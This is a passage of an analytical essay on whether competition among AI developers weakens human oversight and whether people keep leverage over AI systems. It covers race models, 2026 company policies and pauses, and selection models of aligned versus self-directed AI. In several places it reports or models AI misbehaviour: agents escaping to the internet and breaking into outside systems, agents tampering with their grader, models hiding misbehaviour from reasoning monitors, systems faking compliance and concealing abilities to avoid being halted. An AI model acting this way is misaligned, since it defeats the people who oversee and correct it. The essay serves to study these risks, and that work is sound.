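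Researchers also build these simulated worlds so that evolution can work. Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that programs could often survive a mutation. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes earlier experiments by Steen Rasmussen in which programs overwrote their neighbours as they tried to copy themselves, and the populations quickly died out. Nobody designed the internet to help AI systems evolve, and many feral populations might fail for similarly mundane reasons. Systems that could diagnose and repair their own faults would be more likely to last.

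## Does racing weaken human oversight?

A company with no rivals may still skip safety checks, because they cost money or because its managers don't see the danger. The five-link chain requires that competition make it skip more checks. Several mathematical models show when this would happen. We can compare them with what AI companies have done since 2025, when they have loosened some of their limits but have also chosen at times to slow down.

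### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first AI is so powerful that only the winner matters. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets a payoff of 0.

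A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety just below *s* − *d*. The follower's expected payoffs are:

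*if it overtakes the leader: s − d*

*if it lets the leader win: s(1 − e)*

A rival gains by overtaking whenever the leader's safety level, *s*, is greater than *d*/*e*, where *d* is the leader's lead and *e* is the enmity between them. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to *d*/*e* to stay in front. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can keep every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. The follower loses the race in both cases, but the leader takes these risks because the follower might otherwise overtake it.

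In the first case, racing leaves both teams worse off. The leader can expect 0.4 and the follower 0.2, whereas with full precautions they would get 1 and 0.5. Both would gain from an agreement to take precautions if each could check on the other. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster, so it has no reason to sign such an agreement.

The paper's formulas also give the average risk when each team's capability is random. Here are the results for an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2:

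| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race usually increases risk because it narrows the gap between the best two. The exception is when capability matters far more to winning than cutting corners on safety, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

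Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut its precautions. This complicates the case for openness at AI companies, but the result concerns openness about capability. A company could let outsiders inspect its safety work without revealing how far ahead it is. The model also leaves out a drawback of secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

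In the model, the race ends with a single winner. In a multipolar scenario, a company that wins this quarter has to race again in the next, so it may never get far enough ahead to take full precautions. But a company that expects to sell AI for decades also has a reason to be careful, because it has a reputation to protect.

### When a rule would help

*To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race with many rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which take time and money, or ignores them and moves faster. A team that ignores them bears the risk itself, whereas in Armstrong's model a disaster hits everyone.

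When the prize is large and close, the costs of precautions hardly matter and the outcome depends on speed and risk. Suppose careless teams move 1.5 times as fast. Two careful teams would split the prize evenly. Two careless teams would do the same 1.5 times as quickly, but each would keep its half only if it avoided a setback. If the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, carelessness leaves the teams better off on average, and a safety rule would mainly slow useful work.

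But a team's rival may behave differently, and if one team is careful and the other careless, the careless team takes the whole prize. If a rival is equally likely to be either, a team does better by being careless until the risk reaches 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, every team would gain from a rule requiring all of them to be careful, but none would be careful without one. Above 78 percent, teams are careful even without a rule.

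So regulation is most useful when the risk is in the middle range. That range would start lower if setbacks also hurt bystanders, because the public would want regulation even at risks the teams would accept.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes the chance that a team is caught skipping precautions. In its model, teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers reject a careless team's product if they find out about the missing precautions. At 1.5 times the speed, a careless team would take 60 percent of the market from a careful one. A one in three chance of exposure cuts its expected share to 40 percent, the same share the careful team gets if the careless one isn't exposed. Exposure has more effect in a long race, where teams depend on ordinary sales for years, than in a short one, where they depend on the final prize.

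A recent experiment tested how people behave in such a race. In the game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move takes a company one step forward and costs money, while an unsafe move takes it one and a half steps and adds to the chance that it loses everything if it wins. Nobody knows when the race will end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe move more often. Because their choices depended on who was ahead, a taste for risk can't fully explain them. But the players could lose only a prize in a game, which may have made them bolder than an executive facing a real disaster.

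### Racing without cutting precautions

Racing could also weaken oversight by leaving less time for safety research, even if no company cuts its safety budget. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, companies choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Their spending on safety research is fixed, and each year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds.

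Three racing companies would get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that suited all three, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 4 percent. If the companies raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power without slowing down, the chance would fall only to 54 percent.

These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the companies' eagerness to win until they raced at the assumed speed. The finding that the contest for first place explains most of the haste therefore follows partly from these choices. If the 18 months are cut to less than about 13, no degree of eagerness makes the companies choose that speed.

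The comparison between acting alone and acting together depends less on the exact figures. If one company slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gets much less than the full benefit. Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they all published every discovery immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research secret.

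In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the assumption that racing is the best choice whatever others do. They argue that people overestimate what the winner would gain, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, even a selfish government could do better by holding back, though it would need some confidence that its opponents would notice and respond.

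### Where limits have loosened

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards that a dangerous model must have before release. In April 2025 the company added a clause that lets it relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had actually changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its protections stronger than its rival's. The clause closely matches Armstrong's model, since one company's precautions now depend on another's, although OpenAI doesn't have to relax its own.

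Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, named competition as the reason, telling *Time* that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. His explanation is unusually direct evidence that racing can weaken safety commitments.

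A customer can also push for weaker limits. That same month, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Even if the limits were similar, the episode showed AI companies that they could lose the government's business if they refused its demands.

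In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord's audits could make development safer, but each company would still gain as much from going faster.

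Basu adds that the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

In October 2026, an outside review from METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

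If AI systems keep getting more capable, safety that depends on their limited ability won't last. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The two reviews show that one of the companies most vocal about safety was building models faster than it could show them to be safe. They don't show that oversight used to be better, or that rivals caused its weaknesses.

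### Where companies have held back

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now does its most advanced training with no live internet connection and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. It also requires a review before a model passes from researchers to other staff, and another before release.

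The September pause shows that the company cared about more than speed. But it came after a visible failure, and stopping then is easier than waiting because a failure might happen.

AI developers have also asked for outside help in slowing down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a devoted collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

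Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The law would let the government block a dangerous model's training or release. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules itself. It delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, until January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities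 research.

Amodei believes competition can strengthen safety as well as weaken it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Boudry and Friederich make the same argument about airlines, with passengers in the role that engineers have here. This pressure works as long as skilled people are scarce and care about safety, and it may fade as AI takes over more of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to influence others, so it speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

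Outside inspection has improved. For the October review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. That month Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. It can't veto their reports, although it can remove some confidential details. In November OpenAI agreed to similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations, but it can ask them to delay publication. Inspectors with this access could find out whether a company drops checks when a rival catches up, but they have no power to stop it.

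### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues.

Waiting periods do more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. They explain that the delay is short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stronger measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make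 AI more capable, and independent auditors would check that they complied.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
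| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing power | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

Both sets of waiting-period estimates come from the same model, so their rough agreement adds little confidence. Lifland's estimates also assume that the rule covers every small improvement, but a company might find ways around it. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and of these measures, only the cap comes close to adding that much time.

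The delay could still do more for safety than a slowdown of two or three days suggests. Its stated purpose is to protect the next model's weights from theft and to align the model better, and six weeks of work on those problems would help even if AI progress barely slowed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But if Anthropic gives up only a few days of progress, it hasn't shown that a company will accept a serious loss of position in the race for the sake of safety. It may lose more in sales, since customers will wait longer for the new model.

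### The charge of regulatory capture

On the same day at the start of December, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or each other in an open race. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the companies want to cement their position and keep newcomers out.

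The suspicion is reasonable. Licensed testers and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a common speed limit tends to keep the leaders ahead. In Gan's model, the common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and gives no weight to their customers, so the companies would want it even if they cared nothing for the public.

Some details of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge. A company that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with the new law shouldn't protect a company from liability. In any case, a rule can benefit the companies that propose it and also make everyone safer, as speed limiters on lorries do. Legislators could reduce incumbents' advantage by exempting small developers and paying for the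 inspections.

There is no such rule yet. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the companies' September warnings had met political intransigence in Washington.

### Rivalry between states

A law that bound only American companies would leave China free to catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Gan's common rule would add a delay of 51 months, more than four times as long as a 12-month lead. The United States would lose its lead if it slowed down that much alone, so a slowdown on that scale needs China's agreement.

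Lifland argues that if safety will take many years and the United States has only a short lead, it should stop AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It should resume only if China refuses, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei would instead use export controls to protect the lead while seeking cooperation. The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence. American restraint and a modest lead might be enough if that takes two more years, but not if it takes ten.

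China's open-weight models put a different kind of pressure on oversight. Many American companies use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and a user can remove their safeguards. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk. They recommended banning the models from federal contract work and building up American alternatives, which would add a contest over open models to the race.

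Chinese officials also have concerns about losing control. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The essay weakens the claim that China would race whatever others did, though it doesn't commit the government to anything. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

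Formal agreements so far require little. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two states whose rivalry matters most, didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

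Governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If AI systems' time horizons keep doubling at the rate METR most recently estimated, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

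### Competition or something else

Racing is only one possible reason for weak oversight. Managers may underestimate the danger, or nobody may know how to test for it. Even without a rival, a safety check may cost a company more than it saves if people outside the company would bear most of the damage.

Timing could help separate these causes. If competition is the cause, companies would shorten their tests when a rival catches up and lengthen them again when their lead grows. To check this, outsiders would need dated records of how long each test took and who could overrule it. Larsen and Dean's audited figures on computing power would also show whether safety research shrinks after a rival's launch.

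A company's attitude to rules is also evidence of why it races. If it wants to be careful but fears its rivals, it should be reluctant to slow down alone but willing to accept a rule that binds everyone, whereas a company that sees no danger should oppose both. Anthropic's record in 2026 mostly fits the first pattern, since in February it dropped a promise that bound only itself and in the autumn it asked for a common rule. But a company seeking protection from newcomers would also welcome a common rule, so a better test is whether it supports one that would restrict it more than its rivals, such as a longer waiting period for whichever company is ahead.

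If the problem is ignorance rather than racing, a company with a five-year lead would do no better than one in a close race, unless it used the time to learn. METR's criticism of Anthropic fits this explanation at least as well as it fits racing, because no company has a reliable way to rule out misalignment.

The warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly ignored could fit any of these explanations. Competition was to blame if the executives replied that the company couldn't delay while its rivals kept going. But if they replied that the danger was exaggerated, they might have made the same mistake with no rivals at all.

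## Would humans keep any leverage over competing AI systems?

Even if racing weakens oversight, people could still influence AI systems by controlling something the systems need, but only if they can withhold it and tolerate the consequences. The systems' dependence alone wouldn't give people leverage. A virus relies on its host's cells for everything it needs to reproduce, as Hintze points out, but the host can't simply refuse to supply it.

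### What AI systems need from people

Chips are probably the hardest thing for AI systems to make for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that etch the finest features, and on memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that market shares can understate how much customers depend on suppliers they can't easily replace.

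Much of the skill of making chips exists only in workers' heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

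A chip embargo would take years to have a serious effect. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, and developers typically keep training leading models on a chip design for nearly four years after its release. AI systems cut off from new chips could keep running on the ones they had, but they could not multiply much.

Cutting off electricity works much faster. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw roughly as much power as New York State does at its peak. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a large site uses tens to hundreds of megawatts and also needs cooling and a grid that can handle sudden swings in demand. Whoever controls the grid connection can stop the site once its backup supply runs out. AI software may manage power grids long before robots can repair fallen lines.

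People also have to build and maintain the data centres. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a shortage of electricians, pipefitters and welders that limits construction as much as chips and power do. These workers have leverage now, but the industry is trying to train more of them, which will make each one easier to replace.

Money and legal standing are weaker barriers. An AI agent can earn or steal money, and although the law doesn't let it own a bank account, a person or company can hold one for it. A legislature could also give AI systems legal standing without any technical progress. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni discusses a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let AI systems own property and sign contracts, so that they and people could both gain from repeated trade. Mohseni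 objects that such rights restrain an AI only while trading with people is worth more to it than breaking the rules.

People may also be unwilling to withhold what AI needs, because switching off AI that runs hospitals, banks and delivery networks would hurt the people who depend on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who can still do the work without AI, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. Without these, a government might not dare to cut the power even if it had the legal right and the physical means to do so.

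### When AI could manage without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and do all the repairs. Cotra thought this might happen within five years and that it was more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

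Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks that poor software holds humanoid robots back more than poor hardware does. Lee thinks that robot hands are far inferior to human ones and that repair is a bigger obstacle than people realise. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out isn't worth buying. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons counts in Cotra's favour on software, but the tasks METR uses to measure them don't require hands.

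Estimates of robot production vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao (2026) reports an even higher Chinese figure from the head of an industry body and says manufacturers are putting robots to work on trial factory lines.

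One of the middle estimates is 22,000 robots, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. If manufacturers make 44,000 in 2026 and output keeps quadrupling each year, they will have built ten million by the end of the fifth year. If output only doubles each year, reaching ten million will take eight years. So there could be enough robots within Cotra's ten years, and Lee's forecast depends mostly on how well the robots work and how often they break.

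People could lose most of their leverage well before AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI system would need only a small group of willing or coerced people. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because so many small jobs are scattered around the world, such as fixing a machine at a particular mine in Chile. But Lee thinks that AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. The AI would still need workers, but they wouldn't need expertise, so it could more easily replace them with other people.

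### Why helping people could pay

Lo and Zhao examine whether dependence on people would make competing AI systems behave well. They model lineages of many AI instances each. In every cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, an instance can put all its resources into making more copies (self-directed behaviour) or spend some of them on a service to people, such as public health (aligned behaviour). Each lineage inherits an *aligned share*, the fraction of the time its instances tend to help.

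Suppose helping people takes 5 percent of an AI instance's resources and makes those people better at maintaining computers. If they then maintain every lineage's computers equally well, the helpful lineage gets the same benefit as its rivals but grows 5 percent more slowly. After 14 cycles, its size relative to its rivals has fallen by about half. Selection eliminates the helpful lineage even though all the others gain from its help.

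People can influence this competition by choosing which systems to restore after a failure. Copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, perhaps because of a software flaw or an energy shortage. If people restore the systems that have helped them, helping works like insurance, because a lineage that helps grows a little more slowly in normal times but recovers much better after a shock.

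Take a lineage that can't repair itself, and suppose people never mistake a self-directed instance for an aligned one. If its aligned share is *f*, it recovers from a shock in proportion to *f* and grows in normal times in proportion to 1 − *cf*, where *c* is the cost of helping. Because growth compounds, long-run success depends on the average logarithm of growth. Leaving out constants, this is:

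*p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf)*

Here *p* is the chance of a shock in each cycle. The expression is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*. A lineage would die out at the first shock if it never helped, but by always helping it might use resources on more protection than it needed.

If people make mistakes and AI systems can partly repair themselves, the share that selection favours becomes:

*aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1)*

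A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. The other symbols are:

- *s*, the targeting accuracy, is the chance that people restore an aligned instance, and also the chance that they pass over a self-directed one. It has to be above one half.
- *hA* is the AI's own restoration capacity, measured by how many copies an instance can leave after a shock without human help.
- *hH* is the human restoration capacity, the number of extra copies an instance can leave if people restore it.

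With a 2 percent chance of a shock per cycle and a cost of 5 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy | AI self-repair relative to human repair | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 40% |
| 90% | None | 28% |
| 90% | One fifth | 3% |
| 77% | None | 0% |
| 100% | 41% or more | 0% |

Alignment disappears long before AI can repair itself as well as people can. At 90 percent accuracy, it disappears when AI's capacity to repair itself reaches about 23 percent of human capacity.

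The formula leaves out rewards in normal times, which could achieve much more. Suppose people also gave a bonus to instances they judged to be aligned, again with 90 percent accuracy. A bonus worth 6.25 percent of an instance's normal output would make up for what the instance gives up by helping, and selection would favour helping all the time. This supports Cowen's argument that people can use contracts to make good behaviour profitable. But customers will usually reward an AI for helping them, which may not help anyone else.

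### What erodes the incentive

Demand for reliable services already gives companies a reason to keep spare copies. It also encourages them to make shocks rarer and automate repair, and both changes reduce the aligned share.

The change could be sudden if a lineage can choose between helping people and investing in its own backups. Selection favours whichever yields more recovery for the same resources, so once backups yield even slightly more, the aligned share that selection favours drops straight to zero.

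Human leverage can also decline because the number of AI systems grows. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, and AI self-repair starts at one twentieth of human capacity per instance. At 90 percent targeting accuracy, selection favours an aligned share of about 22 percent. If the AI population quadruples, each instance gets a quarter as much human help and the share falls to 3 percent, then to zero with a little more growth. This applies to help from technicians and spare parts, but not to software patches, since the same patch can repair a million copies as easily as one.

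Lo and Zhao assume that each copy acts independently. If all the copies in a lineage act together, the lineage can't spread its risk by having only some of them help, so selection favours either complete alignment or none. In the worked example without self-repair, their formula gives full alignment if targeting accuracy is above about 92.5 percent and none below it. At 90 percent, coordination reduces the aligned share from 28 percent to zero. Coordinated action may be the more realistic case, since Amodei described the agents in the Hugging Face incident as behaving like a devoted collective.

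Selection in the model can be very slow, however. In simulations that started with well-behaved AI systems and then removed human control, the median time to approach the favoured share was between 600 and 2,200 cycles. Even with a new cycle every three months, that is at least 150 years. Laws and technology would change many times in that period, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to where AI will end up. Early results could also be misleading, because the aligned share still averaged at least 87 percent over the first 50 cycles, even though it was heading for between 20 and 48 percent.

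### When some alignment is too little

The share that selection favours may not be enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly or shrink. Both effects become stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they can become, the required aligned share is:

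*harm from self-directed activity ÷ (harm + benefit from aligned activity)*

If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, more than half of all activity must be aligned for the good to outweigh the harm. The worked example reaches only 40 percent, even in its best case. A share of 28 percent is enough only if a unit of aligned activity does at least 2.6 times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm.

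In the model, when AI can outgrow the human population without human repair, humans die out if the aligned share of AI stays below the required level, and both populations grow if it is above that level. AI that can't repair itself at all doesn't drive humans to extinction, because a shrinking human population can restore fewer systems, so the next shocks reduce the AI population and its harmful influence.

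In another simulation, AI could repair itself, but people's repair capacity grew with their numbers. Humans won the race within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs with the same starting point. In one successful run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew and alignment rose. In an unsuccessful run, there was only one shock, and AI became too abundant before alignment was high enough. Frequent failures helped people, so there is a tension between making AI reliable and keeping it dependent on us.

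Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI systems couldn't repair themselves. Only 2.4 percent of the combinations produced enough alignment. When rewards in normal times were worth 20 percent of an instance's output, the figure rose to 36.4 percent. Nobody has measured the parameters, so these percentages aren't probabilities of survival. The chance of a shock is especially uncertain because there is no record of failures on the scale the model requires.

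Lo and Zhao also assume the effects on human numbers in their model, rather than deriving them from an account of how people would earn a living or get food. The model measures human survival rather than influence, so a large and growing population would count as a success even if it had no say in any important decision.

### Penalties that reward appearances

While people control deployment, they can stop a badly behaved system from spreading, as well as choose which systems to restore. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces the number of copies a system leaves if inspectors judge it to be self-directed. Suppose that helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent, escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent, and inspectors get one judgement in ten wrong.

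Selection then favours real compliance only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Systems do better by ignoring the rules if the penalty is weaker, and by faking compliance if it is stronger. Faking does better under strong penalties because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake, while a system that has spent resources on faking compliance convincingly is never punished. Better inspection would widen the range that favours real compliance more reliably than harsher punishment would.

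Lo and Zhao cite some evidence of this in practice. In one experiment, developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. In the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

A rule that halts AI systems once they become very capable would create a similar problem. Mohseni shows that if hiding an ability takes little effort and is hard to detect, every highly capable system, aligned or not, has a reason to appear weaker. An aligned system might hide its abilities because it expects to do more good if people let it continue.

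People's ability to impose penalties may fade too. Keeping the skills to manage without AI is a burden, and those skills help only when AI fails. In Lo and Zhao's model, the share of people who stay independent settles at the chance of a serious AI failure in a human generation divided by the burden of independence. If that chance is 6 percent and the burden is 30 percent, only a fifth of people stay independent, and they can impose only a fifth of the maximum penalty.

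### Whether people would act together

The argument so far assumes that humans act as one party and restore whichever systems have helped humanity. In a race, however, rival companies and governments own the systems. A company whose product fails will usually restore it as fast as it can, without first checking whether the product has benefited the public.

Suppose careful people restore systems with 90 percent accuracy and everyone else treats aligned and self-directed systems alike. In the worked example without self-repair, if careful people make 80 percent of the decisions, the aligned share falls from 28 to 12 percent. If they make fewer than about 69 percent, it falls to zero. A few large owners who always restored their own systems could therefore cancel out everyone else's efforts.

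Each owner might choose to restore the systems that had served it best, which would select for loyalty to owners and do little for anyone else.

People who check how an AI has behaved also have a reason to stop, because checking takes them time and money, while everybody benefits if it makes AI systems safer. In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit a tendency to check or not to check. If the benefits are completely shared, those who check have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. Checking can survive if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people are already checking.

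Inheritance is an odd way to model this, since people can change their habits within a year and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. That would solve the problem within one country, but the problem would remain between countries, because a state that spends heavily on checking also makes AI safer for its rivals, who can use the money they save to race.

Mohseni finds that competition among AI systems for people's labour and cooperation would increase what the systems offer in return, but only up to a limit. If AI could produce 70 percent as much without people as with them, rival systems would offer at most 30 percent of the resources for human help. At 95 percent, they would offer at most 5 percent, however many systems were bidding. Copies of one model, or systems with the same owner, might also make a single joint offer instead of bidding against each other.

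Competition among people lowers the price they can charge AI systems. If several groups can supply the same thing, an AI can buy from the cheapest, and each group ends up with no more than it would get without a deal. So people keep leverage only if they supply something an AI can't buy elsewhere, or if the suppliers agree not to undercut each other. Threats work only for a while, because the power to destroy a fixed number of data centres matters less as AI builds more of them.

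### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Lo and Zhao treat humans and AI as two populations that help or harm each other. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers whether they could instead merge into one evolving unit, much as two kinds of microbe once merged to form the ancestor of our cells. Rainey, a biologist, describes three routes:

- *AI that doesn't reproduce.* Long-lived central systems organise so much of life that people who fit in with them do better than people who don't. This changes human evolution but doesn't create a new unit that reproduces.
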